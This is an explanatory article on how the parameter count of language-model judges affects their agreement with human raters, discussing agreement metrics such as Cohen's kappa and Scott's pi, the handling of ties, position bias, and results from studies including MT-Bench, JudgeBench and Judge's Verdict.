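# How the size of a language-model judge affects its agreement with human raters

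## What a judge model does and how its agreement with people is measured

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades the output of other language models in place of a human rater. Developers need many verdicts on which of two answers is better, or whether an answer is right, and human raters are slow and must be paid. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid their raters, mostly graduate students, about $35 an hour. A judge model gives a verdict in seconds. Developers now use judge models to rank chatbots, pick the best of several draft answers, and provide feedback for training new models.

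The judges that researchers test range in size from one or two billion parameters (the numerical weights set during training) to hundreds of billions, though some makers keep the number secret. Small judges cost less to run, so they would be preferable if they judged as well as large ones. Whether they do depends on two things that are easily confused: the kind of verdict the judge has to match and how researchers count a match.

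### Inputs and outputs

Zheng and colleagues describe three set-ups. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question, two answers and instructions, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In their standard prompt, they instruct the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, not to favour an answer for its position or length, and to give a short explanation followed by A or B for the better answer or C for a tie. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer from 1 to 10. Two such scores can also be used to compare answers, with equal scores counted as a tie. In reference-guided grading, the judge also sees a reference solution. On a small test with mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

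*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives judge models the narrowest version of the job. Each judge receives a trivia question, a list of accepted answers and one model's response, and may answer only "correct" or "incorrect".

A judge can also fail to give a verdict. Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, as a judge. Depending on the prompt, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its replies did not follow the required format, so a program could not read them. Researchers who compare a small judge with a large one have to decide how to handle such replies, because leaving them out makes the small judge look better than it is.

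### What counts as a judge's size

The sizes of open models are published, but those of closed models can only be guessed. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compares 21 judges from nine companies, and its list of judges gives maker, tier, release date and price but has no column for parameter count. Price is a poor substitute for size. On that list, GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with roughly 120 billion parameters, costs $0.15 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read), while Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, costs $0.20.

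Part of the explanation is that GPT-oss is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many parallel blocks, and a small routing network sends each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8x22B, another judge on the list, has about 141 billion parameters but uses only about 39 billion for any one token. Either number could count as its size. The total is probably the better guide to how much the model can store, and the active share to how much computation it uses per token. Judging depends on both, and there is no obvious way to combine them into one figure. A reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before its verdict also uses far more computation than its parameter count suggests. Norman and colleagues switched this reasoning off, or cut it to a minimum, wherever the provider allowed it.

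Closed models can at best be ranked by size within one company's range. GPT-5.4-mini is presumably smaller than GPT-5.4, but only OpenAI knows by how much. Even that ranking isn't useful across generations, because a newer "mini" model may have had better training than an older full-size one. The cleanest comparisons use open models of one family and generation, such as the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that Thakur and colleagues include among their judges.

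### Preference, correctness and three benchmarks

A human preference label records which of two answers a person liked better, while a correctness label comes from an objective check, such as a known answer or a program that passes its tests. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) propose that an answer should first do what the question asks, then be correct, and only then appeal through its style. For a question about the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better reply than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt the question. Tan and colleagues argue that human raters follow this order on easy questions but not on hard ones, where they lack the time to check a proof and prefer the longer or more plausible answer.

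MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built, is the standard collection of preference labels. It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories from writing and roleplay to mathematics and coding. Six models answered every question, and 58 expert raters compared the answers in pairs, casting about 3,000 votes. These votes are opinions, which raters are sometimes willing to change. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

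JudgeBench labels answers only for correctness. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions with known answers several times each. They kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. The 350 pairs cover general knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). Since one model wrote both answers, a judge gets little help from differences in style and cannot favour its own text over another model's. However, the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o, because they come from questions it could not answer reliably.

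On JudgeBench, the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. A verdict that changes with the order counts as wrong, and so does a tie in both orders. A judge that guessed at random, independently in each order, would be right in both on only 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. Norman and colleagues take only one verdict per pair in their agreement runs, so their JudgeBench accuracies are not directly comparable with those of Tan and colleagues.

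The labels in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) fall between the two kinds. The benchmark tests reward models, which are similar to judges. A reward model reads one answer and returns a number that developers use to train other models. Each item has a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one, and the model scores a win if it rates the chosen answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. The main set has 2,985 items. Nearly half have labels that are close to correctness labels, with 984 pairs of working and buggy code and 447 pairs of right and wrong mathematics. The rest cover chat, trick instructions and safety, where the chosen answer is often a refusal. Some chat pairs are very easy, such as an MT-Bench answer rated 10 against one rated 1. A high score on RewardBench therefore reflects a mix of abilities, and the benchmark has also become less demanding over time. Its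 successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses new human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average.

### Raw agreement and the trouble with ties

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. For pairwise comparisons, it can be calculated with ties as a third possible verdict, in which case two random raters would agree a third of the time, or with ties left out, in which case they would agree half the time.

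Whether ties are counted changes the agreement rate a good deal, even between people. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that two human raters agreed on 63% of first-turn comparisons and 67% of second-turn ones with ties counted, and on 81% and 82% without ties. These figures are the baseline for any judge on this benchmark. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time without ties does about as well as another person would, so nobody should expect 100%.

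GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time without ties, above the 81% agreement between humans. That does not make it a better rater than a person, because any judge that tracks the majority has an advantage over an individual on this measure. If three people vote A, A and B on some pair, only one of the three pairings of voters agrees, so human-human agreement is one third, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compute how often a single human agrees with the majority of human votes, which is 90% on the first turn and 91% on the second without ties. GPT-4 was some way below these figures, which are the real upper limit.

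Leaving out ties can also hide a judge's position bias. Zheng and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes, so dropping ties removes the pairs on which position swayed the judge. They ran several judges on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors on 87% of 1,944 comparisons and GPT-3.5 on 83% of 1,567. With ties included, agreement was 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 looked nearly as good without ties because more of the pairs it could not decide were left out.

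Raw agreement also depends on how much the compared answers differ in quality. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4's agreement with people rises from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart. A benchmark made up mostly of unequal pairs will therefore produce high agreement for every judge, including small ones.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy for agreement that comes about by luck. Its formula is

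κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement one would expect if the two raters gave out their labels independently, each at their own usual rates. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Take a judge that agrees with people on 85% of items, with two labels that both sides use equally often. Then p_e = 0.5, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70.

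Kappa can also mislead when the correct label is the same on every item. According to Norman and colleagues, RewardBench's standard set-up for judges that write out their verdicts always puts the chosen answer first, so the correct label is always "A". If a judge says "A" on 90% of items, observed and expected agreement are both 0.90 and kappa is zero, as it is for every judge, good or bad. Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the positions to make kappa meaningful.

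Their headline result needs more careful interpretation. They write that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, and present the 37-point gap as the amount by which raw agreement overstates how well judges match people. The worked example above gave a kappa of 0.70 for the same 85%, which leaves 22 of those points to be explained.

Ties appear to explain the mismatch between the raw agreement of 85% and the kappa of 0.48. Norman and colleagues exclude pairs that the human declared a tie from raw agreement, but when they explain kappa, they treat MT-Bench as having three labels (A, B and tie) and put chance agreement at about one third. With those numbers, 85% would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.78, which is even further from 0.48. A kappa of 0.48 with three balanced labels implies raw agreement of only about 65%. That is close to the 66% Zheng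 and colleagues found for GPT-4 on this benchmark when they counted ties, compared with 85% when they didn't.

The 85% and 0.48 figures describe different sets of pairs. Putting the ties back lowers agreement from 85% to 65%, and correcting for chance lowers it from 65% to 0.48. By this reckoning, the chance correction accounts for 17 of the 37 points. That share depends a little on the assumptions, and would be 21 points if the judge never declared a tie and people did so on about 19% of pairs. Chance correction cannot account for the whole drop, because p_e would then have to be about 0.71, which with two labels means that one of them makes up about 83% of all verdicts.

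Norman and colleagues offer another explanation, that the balanced labels of MT-Bench raise chance agreement. But the formula shows that, for a given number of labels, chance agreement is lowest when raters use them all equally often, and it is lower with three balanced labels than with two. The advice from Norman and colleagues to report kappa next to raw agreement is still sound, as long as both cover the same items.

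A judge's kappa is easier to interpret when compared with the kappa between two people. If the three labels are balanced, human-human agreement of 63% and 67% on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45 and 0.50. A judge with a kappa of 0.48 on these questions is therefore about level with a second human rater, even though 0.48 sounds mediocre.

### Scott's pi and rank correlation

Thakur and colleagues prefer Scott's pi, which has the same formula as kappa but a different p_e. Kappa's p_e is calculated from each rater's own label rates. Pi's is calculated from the average of the two raters' rates, as if both drew from one common distribution, so a difference in their rates counts as part of the disagreement. This gives a judge that is too generous a lower score than kappa would. Say people pass 50 of 100 answers, and a judge passes those 50 plus 30 that should have failed. They agree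 on 70 items. For kappa, p_e = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50, which gives 0.40. For pi, the pooled rate of passing is 0.65, so p_e = 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, which gives 0.34. The two measures are equal when both raters pass answers at the same rate.

Human raters can agree very closely when a question has a clear answer. On the trivia task of Thakur and colleagues, they agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, with a pi of 0.96. A judge's disagreement with people is therefore much more likely to be an error on that task than on MT-Bench.

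Often, though, single verdicts matter less than the ranking, since a developer may only want to know which of several models is best. The natural measure is then a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which compares the order in which the judge and the human place the models. It equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. If two orders of nine models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, the correlation is still above 0.98. A judge that scores every model ten points lower than the human does has a correlation of 1, because the order is the same.

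A judge can therefore rank models much as people do while agreeing poorly with them on single answers. Thakur and colleagues included a simple baseline that passes an answer whenever it contains one of the accepted strings. Its pi was 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.99. Mistral 7B, a small judge, had a pi of 0.66 and a rank correlation of 0.98. GPT-4 Turbo had a pi of 0.87 but ranked the models no better than either. A small judge may be enough for ranking models of clearly different quality. High rank correlation is little assurance when the judge is used to filter training data or check individual answers, because each wrong verdict matters there.

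### Tilt and sharpness

None of these measures shows why a judge errs, which matters for understanding the effect of size. A larger judge might show less bias because its bias is weaker, or because it more often identifies the better answer clearly, so the bias decides fewer verdicts. A simple model separates these two explanations.

Lambert and colleagues give the standard formula for preferences between two answers, the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a quality score r, and the probability that a rater prefers the first is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Divide through by exp(r₁) and this becomes σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0. Now add two numbers that belong to the judge:

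P(choose the first answer) = σ(s·Δ + b)

Here Δ is the quality of the first answer minus that of the second, s is how sensitive the judge is to that difference, and b is a fixed bias toward the answer shown first, which is 0 for an unbiased judge.

Suppose two judges with the same tilt, b = 0.8, compare a pair of answers whose quality differs by 0.5. The first judge has s = 1 and the second has s = 4. The figures below illustrate the arithmetic and are not measurements of any real judge.

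| | s = 1 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the first answer when it is the better one | 79% | 94% |
| Chooses the first answer when it is the worse one | 57% | 23% |
| Chooses the first answer, averaged over both orders | 68% | 59% |
| Excess over an even 50% | 18 points | 9 points |
| Chooses the better answer, averaged over both orders | 61% | 86% |

The sharper judge shows half as much position bias in the fourth row, but both judges have the same underlying preference for the first answer. When two answers are equally good, each judge picks the first one 69% of the time.

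Sharpness and the quality gap enter the formula only as a product, so on a fixed set of pairs a sharper judge behaves just as a duller judge would on easier pairs. Zheng and colleagues' data show how strong the effect of easier pairs can be. Using the same prompt throughout, they had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5's answers with those of three other models, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 67.5% of cases against Claude-v1, a close rival of GPT-3.5, 73.8% against Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% against the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

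The same tilt affects the two judges in the table differently. For even odds, the second answer has to be better by 0.8 units of quality at s = 1, but by only 0.2 at s = 4. The tilt is therefore less likely to change the sharper judge's verdict, which may be what matters to someone who only wants good verdicts. But the tilt has its full effect on both judges when two answers are close in quality, as they are when a developer compares two versions of one model.

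The same reasoning applies to other biases. If a term for the difference in length, or for which answer the judge wrote, replaces the fixed b, the judge's preference for long answers or for its own text will also seem to weaken as s grows.

Counting verdicts on ordinary pairs is not enough to separate b from s. If the judge's probabilities are available, we can calculate the log-odds of choosing the answer shown first in each order. Under the model, the average of the two is b. In the example, the log-odds are 1.3 and 0.3 for the first judge and 2.8 and −1.2 for the second, so b is 0.8 for both. However, Norman and colleagues note that most of the providers in their study do not release these probabilities. The other method is to test judges on answers of nearly equal quality. Zheng and colleagues did this by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asking the judge to compare the two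 answers, which keeps Δ small, though seldom exactly zero.

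## Agreement with human labels from one billion parameters to the frontier

Larger judges usually agree with people more often than smaller ones do, as expected if they are more sensitive to differences in quality, but the gain depends on the task. When judges mark answers against a reference, the smallest models do little better than chance, while the best agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. People agree with each other much less when choosing between two open-ended replies, and on that task a judge with 8 billion parameters agrees with people only somewhat less often than another person does.

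Early evidence that size matters came from *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which compared three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 as labellers for training a summarizer on a model's preferences instead of people's. The smallest, XS, picked the same summary as people 62.7% of the time, compared with 73.8% for S and 78.0% for L. Guessing would give 50%. Google did not publish the parameter counts, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the gain from S to L was smaller because size had begun to matter less or because the two models were closer in size.

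### Marking answers against a reference

Thakur and colleagues had nine models answer 400 questions from TriviaQA, a public quiz collection. Six of the models were versions of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each with and without chat training), two were versions of Mistral 7B, and one was GPT-4 Turbo. Eleven judge models and a human rater then marked the 3,600 answers. One human rater per answer was enough because three raters had agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 1,200.

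The smallest judge, Gemma 2B, reached a Scott's pi of 0.26 with human labels. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.88 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.87, all below the 0.96 between people. Size predicts agreement poorly for the judges in between, as the five with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 0.47 to 0.77.

Llama 2's agreement with human raters, measured by pi, rises from 0.47 at 7 billion parameters to 0.74 at 13 billion, then falls to 0.69 at 70 billion. The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the fall, because when Thakur and colleagues drew five samples of 300 from the 400 questions, the standard deviation of pi was about 0.01 for the 70B model and less for the 13B one. The 70B model marks nearly every answer it is unsure about as correct, which lowers its agreement more than its extra knowledge raises it.

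At a fixed size of 8 billion parameters, pi rises from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.77 for Llama 3.1, the next release. That gain of 0.18 is larger than the 0.11 that Llama 3.1 gains by going from 8 to 70 billion parameters, but smaller than the 0.29 that Llama 3 gains from the same increase in size. Both 70B models reach 0.88, so the apparent benefit of size depends mostly on how good the 8B model was.

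The prompt also affects small and large judges differently. Thakur and colleagues tried four prompts, ranging from a bare instruction of about 45 tokens to about 300 tokens of guidelines and examples. The three best judges agreed with people about equally well under all four, and slightly better with detailed guidelines. The others mostly agreed less with people as the prompts got longer. A researcher who writes a detailed prompt for a large judge and reuses it for a small one will therefore overstate the effect of size.

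*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the pattern holds on answers longer than those to trivia questions, using replies from systems that look up documents before answering. It covered 54 judges, of which 43 were open models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and 11 were closed. The 1,994 items came from six collections, including reading comprehension, technical questions and corporate documents. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and the reply, and graded the reply as wrong, partly right or right. It graded each reply twice, with the order of the reference and the reply swapped, and Han and colleagues averaged the two grades. Three trained annotators also graded every item, and the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801.

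A judge's own kappa is the average of its kappas with the three annotators. The table lists this average for eight of the open families that Han and colleagues tested at more than one size. Qwen3 14B is from an earlier release than the other two Qwen3 models.

| Family | Under 10 billion | 10 to 50 billion | 70 billion and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 0.005; 3B: 0.626 | | |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.560 | 12B: 0.686; 27B: 0.812 | |
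| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.532 | 32B: 0.753 | 72B: 0.785 |
| Llama 3 | 8B: 0.699 | | 70B: 0.811 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.730 | | 70B: 0.798; 405B: 0.790 |
| Qwen3 | 4B: 0.749 | 14B: 0.705; 30B: 0.780 | |
| Mixtral | | 8x7B: 0.754 | 8x22B: 0.813 |
| GPT-oss | | 20B: 0.765 | 120B: 0.756 |

Llama 3.2 1B's scores were unrelated to human scores. Agreement rises steeply with size from there, and most of the gain comes by about 30 billion parameters. Qwen2.5's agreement rises by 0.22 between 7 and 32 billion parameters, but by only 0.03 more at 72 billion. Llama 3.1's does not improve between 70 and 405 billion. One would expect agreement to level off here, since the models at the top of the table already agree with a human annotator about as well as another annotator does.

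Han and colleagues draw a different conclusion. They write that size "isn't the determining factor" and point out that their most human-like open judges have between 30 and 72 billion parameters. To see what this means, one has to know how they define human-like. First, they drop every judge whose grades correlate with the average human grade at less than 0.80, which leaves 36. For the rest they compute

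z = (κ_judge − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of annotators. A judge with z between −1 and 1 counts as human-like, and one above 1 as "super-consistent". There are 23 judges in the first group and 4 in the second.

The list of most human-like judges therefore ranks them by how close their agreement is to the human average, not by how high it is. Qwen3-30B-A3B is first, with a kappa of 0.780. Gemma 3 27B, with 0.812, is not on the list because its agreement is too high. Reading "most human-like" as "best" would suggest that judges peak between 30 and 72 billion parameters, which the data don't show. The human-like group includes models from 12 billion parameters (Mistral NeMo) to 405 billion.

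In these data, no open judge with fewer than 12 billion parameters made it into either group. The July 2025 version of Qwen3 4B came closest, with a kappa of 0.749, against 0.753 for the weakest judge that passed. No other model of that size came near.

The z-scores also seem inconsistent with the published formula. The formula computes μ and σ only from pairs of people, so two judges with equal kappas should have equal z-scores. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o have almost the same kappa, 0.730 and 0.728, but their z-scores are −2.73 and −1.55. Han and colleagues mention that the human average varies with the judge in the group, which the formula does not explain. Even without this discrepancy, σ would be unreliable because it comes from only three pairs of annotators. The kappas are therefore safer for studying the effect of judge size.

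As on MT-Bench, a judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other is not necessarily a better rater than a person. Han and colleagues do not determine whether the four super-consistent judges are more reliable or just miss subtle differences on which people reasonably disagree.

### Choosing between two open-ended replies

Most developers don't have a reference answer for every question and want to know which of two replies people would prefer. For that task, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) provide the clearest evidence of how a judge's size affects its agreement with people, in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*. They gave six sizes of Qwen2.5 model the same prompt and compared the verdicts with 6,500 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. They counted ties as a third verdict, so random guessing would match the human votes about 33% of the time.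 They also compared each judge's ranking of 26 chatbots with the ranking from human votes.

| Parameters | Agreement with human votes | Rank correlation over 26 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 36% | 0.09 |
| 1.5 billion | 37% | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 42% | 0.82 |
| 7 billion | 45% | 0.83 |
| 32 billion | 48% | 0.90 |
| 72 billion | 50% | 0.88 |

Agreement rises by 14 points from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, or about 2 points per doubling. The largest jump, 5 points, comes with the doubling from 1.5 to 3 billion. Above 7 billion, the gain slows to about 1.5 points per doubling, but there is no sign that it stops at 72 billion. The standard deviation of each agreement figure is 0.6 points, so most of the increases from one model size to the next are too large to be noise.

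For comparison with the 50% figure, a rule that always picks the longer reply agrees with the votes 42% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter judge only matches this rule, and the two smaller judges fall below it. So a developer who uses a judge of that size with a plain prompt gets no more agreement than a character count would provide.

The upper end is harder to interpret because Salinas and colleagues do not report how often two visitors would agree on the same pair. The 64% that GPT-4 reached on Arena votes in the study by Zheng and colleagues is not a fair comparison. It comes from a different sample, and Zheng and colleagues counted verdicts that changed with the order of the replies as ties, which gives a judge more chances to match a human tie. A judge that rarely declares ties gets almost every human tie wrong, however well it distinguishes good replies from bad.

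A fixed prompt may suit large models better, as it did on the trivia task. Salinas and colleagues also searched 4,480 judge configurations, which partly addresses this concern. The configurations combined seven open models, 80 prompts, four temperatures (settings for how random the output is) and showing the replies in either one order or both. The choice of model mattered most, and larger models were generally better, but the format of the verdict mattered almost as much. Asking for a score out of 10 for each reply worked best at every size. Complicated formats were a bigger problem for small models, and an example in the prompt helped large models but hurt small ones.

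They then picked the best configuration in each of three size classes and tested it on 3,000 new votes. The judge under 10 billion parameters agreed with people on 45% of the votes, the one under 32 billion on 47% and the one under 72 billion on 49%. The large judge therefore still had an advantage of about 4 points over the small one when each class had a prompt that suited it. On a second set of human labels, the test set for a trained judge called PandaLM, the small judge agreed with people on 67%, the middle one on 78% and the large one on 76%.

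We can learn little about the largest commercial models from open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The best source on the commercial models is Norman and colleagues, who ran 21 judges in March and April 2026, all at temperature 0 and with the same comparison prompt. They used one verdict per item to measure agreement, three to five repeated verdicts to measure consistency, and both orders of each pair to measure bias. They collected about 541,000 verdicts in 118 runs. The human preference labels come from 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons.

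The table pairs small and large judges from the same company. For the closed models, "smaller" means a lower place in the maker's range.

| Smaller judge | Kappa | Larger judge | Kappa | Difference | Same generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.396 | GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.055 | yes |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.019 | yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 | GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.081 | yes |
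| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.447 | 0.010 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.484 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.005 | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.054 | no |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | none tested | | | |

The larger judge agrees more with the human labels in every pair, but often only slightly. Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the 2,391 comparisons were independent, the sampling error of each kappa would be roughly 0.015, but the real error is probably larger because the comparisons come from only 80 questions. The gaps for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.6 could therefore be due to chance, while those for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 probably are not.

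The kappas of all 21 judges fall in an equally narrow range, from 0.376 (GPT-5.4-mini) to 0.511 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Raw agreement, excluding human ties, ranges only from 79% to 85%. Newer models hardly do better. GPT-4o from May 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025 both have a kappa of 0.451, and GPT-5.4 from March 2026 has one of 0.457. On JudgeBench, where every pair has a right answer, the spread among the same 21 judges is more than four times as wide.

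The most likely reason for the narrow band is that there is little room above it. Two human raters on MT-Bench agree with a kappa of roughly 0.45 to 0.50, as calculated earlier from Zheng and colleagues' figures. Most of the large judges are already in or near that range, and extra capability will not help a judge predict a vote on which people are split. Qwen 3 8B, at 0.406, is perhaps 0.05 to 0.10 short of a second human rater, which is a respectable result for a model of its size.

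Ties account for part of the remaining differences. Only kappa takes human ties into account here, so one judge can have a higher kappa than another with the same raw agreement if its ties match people's more closely. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 have nearly the same raw agreement (83.1% and 83.0%) but differ by 0.019 in kappa. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 differ by 0.2 percentage points in raw agreement and by 0.046 in kappa.

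### Ranking models with a weak judge

In the Qwen2.5 series above, the 3-billion-parameter judge does no better than the longest-reply rule on single votes, but its ranking of 26 chatbots has a correlation of 0.82 with the human ranking. The correlation is only slightly higher for larger judges. It is 0.90 with 32 billion parameters and 0.88 with 72 billion, a difference within sampling error.

This is because a ranking averages over many verdicts, so random errors cancel out. Suppose two models beat a baseline on 55% and 45% of questions. A judge that gives the wrong verdict at random on 40% of questions will shrink the gap from 10 points to 2. With 500 questions per model, the standard error of the gap is about 3.2 points, so this judge ranks the two models correctly only about 74% of the time. A judge that is wrong at random on 20% of questions measures a gap of 6 points and ranks them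 correctly about 97% of the time. But with 10,000 questions per model, the worse judge is right more than 99% of the time. More questions can therefore make up for a weak judge, at least when its errors are random. Consistent with this, Salinas and colleagues found that rank correlation improved as they added questions, while agreement on single votes did not change.

The choice of prompts also matters. Salinas and colleagues took half of theirs from Alpaca-Eval, a fairly easy set, and half from Arena-Hard, a difficult and often technical one. Small judges ranked the chatbots better with the easy prompts. The hard prompts separate strong chatbots more clearly, but only if the judge can follow the answers.

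Errors do not always cancel, though. In the trivia study, Mistral 7B passed more answers than people did for all nine models, by 5 to 18 percentage points. Because it overrated all of them, its ranking stayed close to the human one. Gemma 2B overrated some models and underrated others. It passed 87% of the answers from the base version of Llama 2 13B, where people passed 73%, and 41% from the chat version, where people passed 57%. It also ranked GPT-4 Turbo, the best model by a wide margin, fourth, and adding more questions would not correct that ranking.

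Mistral 7B's published rank correlation of 0.98, equal to that of GPT-4 Turbo, is an average over five random draws of six of the nine models. Ranking all nine by the scores that Thakur and colleagues list gives a correlation of 0.93 for Mistral 7B and 0.97 for GPT-4 Turbo. This difference should be read cautiously, because people scored three of the models within one point of each other, which makes their order nearly arbitrary. But Mistral 7B also ranked the chat version of Llama 2 13B above two models that people scored 4 and 6 points higher, so a developer using it to choose among those three would have picked the wrong one.

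Rank correlation in this study has no clear relation to judge size. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same published rank correlation, 0.94, although their pi values are 0.47 and 0.88. The nine models being ranked have human scores from 56% to 92%, so most of the order is easy to get right, and the rest depends on a few models with similar scores. This test is too coarse to separate judges, so the equal correlations are not good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter judge ranks close competitors as well as a 70-billion-parameter one.

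### Judges that repeat themselves

Someone without human labels might check a small judge by running it several times and seeing whether the verdicts match. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested this check on two models that run on a local computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters gave three answers to each of 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge did so three times with the same scoring guide.

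Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 for Llama (95% interval about 0.15 to 0.41) and 0.340 for Qwen (about 0.18 to 0.49). The difference between those correlations may well be chance. Llama's scores differed from the human average by a mean of 28 points and Qwen's by 19, mostly because both judges scored too high. Disagreement among the human raters cannot explain the judges' poor agreement with them, because the nine raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967.

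Norman and colleagues found the same mismatch among larger and newer models. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the 17 judges they tested for it, 0.992 on MT-Bench, but the fourth-lowest kappa of all 21. GPT-5.4 was less consistent, at 0.932, but agreed with people more. A judge with little randomness in its output will repeat its mistakes as consistently as its correct verdicts.

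Tiwari had no larger judge for comparison, so the study does not show that these correlations are low because the judges are small. The answers are also unusual because they came from GPT-2, a tiny model from an earlier era, and few developers need a judge for text of that quality. In *Judge's Verdict*, the same two models saw a reference answer, and their grades had much higher correlations with the average human grade, at 0.78 (Llama 3 8B) and 0.67 (Qwen2.5 7B). The questions, answers and scoring scale differ between the two studies, so not all of this gap is due to the reference. But it makes sense that a small judge would depend on a reference, which lets it compare two texts instead of relying on its own knowledge.

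### How much of the difference is size

Few of these comparisons vary only model size. The Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 series come closest, but even there, a developer may train its small models on different data or for longer. The curves therefore show what a user gets from a larger model in the family, rather than the effect of parameter count alone.

The pairs of closed models isolate the effect of size less well. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 came out on the same day, but they may differ in training as well as size. Settings can also affect the comparison. Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off for Gemini 2.5 Flash but gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a budget of 128 tokens, which may account for some of the 0.010 difference between them. They also turned it off for GPT-5.4-mini, which may have contributed to its last place, since a small model may depend more on working through a comparison before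 deciding.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differ in generation as well as size, and Opus's newer training may account for most of the 0.054 difference in kappa between them. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 hold the same place in Anthropic's range but were released nine months apart, and kappa rises from 0.440 for the older model to 0.484 for the newer one. From Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6, it rises by only another 0.005. Without a Haiku 4.6 or an Opus 4.5 in the data, there is no way to be sure how much of the difference comes from training.

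Comparisons between models from different companies are the least informative about the effect of size. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B has a slightly higher kappa than Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters but is a year older. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21, ahead of GPT-5.4. In the data of Han and colleagues, six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 0.532 (Qwen2.5 7B) to 0.730 (Llama 3.1 8B). That spread is about as large as the gain from more than quadrupling the size of Qwen2.5. Qwen3 4B beats Qwen2.5 7B by 0.217 although it has just over half as many parameters.

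A model with more parameters can agree less with human raters. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick are mixture-of-experts models that both use 17 billion parameters per token, but Maverick has 128 experts to Scout's 16 and a lower kappa, 0.712 compared with 0.768. GPT-5-chat, at 0.720, is also well below the older GPT-4.5, at 0.806. One possible explanation is that some strong models are stricter than people about partly correct replies, which would lower their agreement with human grades even where the model's grade is better justified. Han and colleagues had no independent check on whose grades were right.

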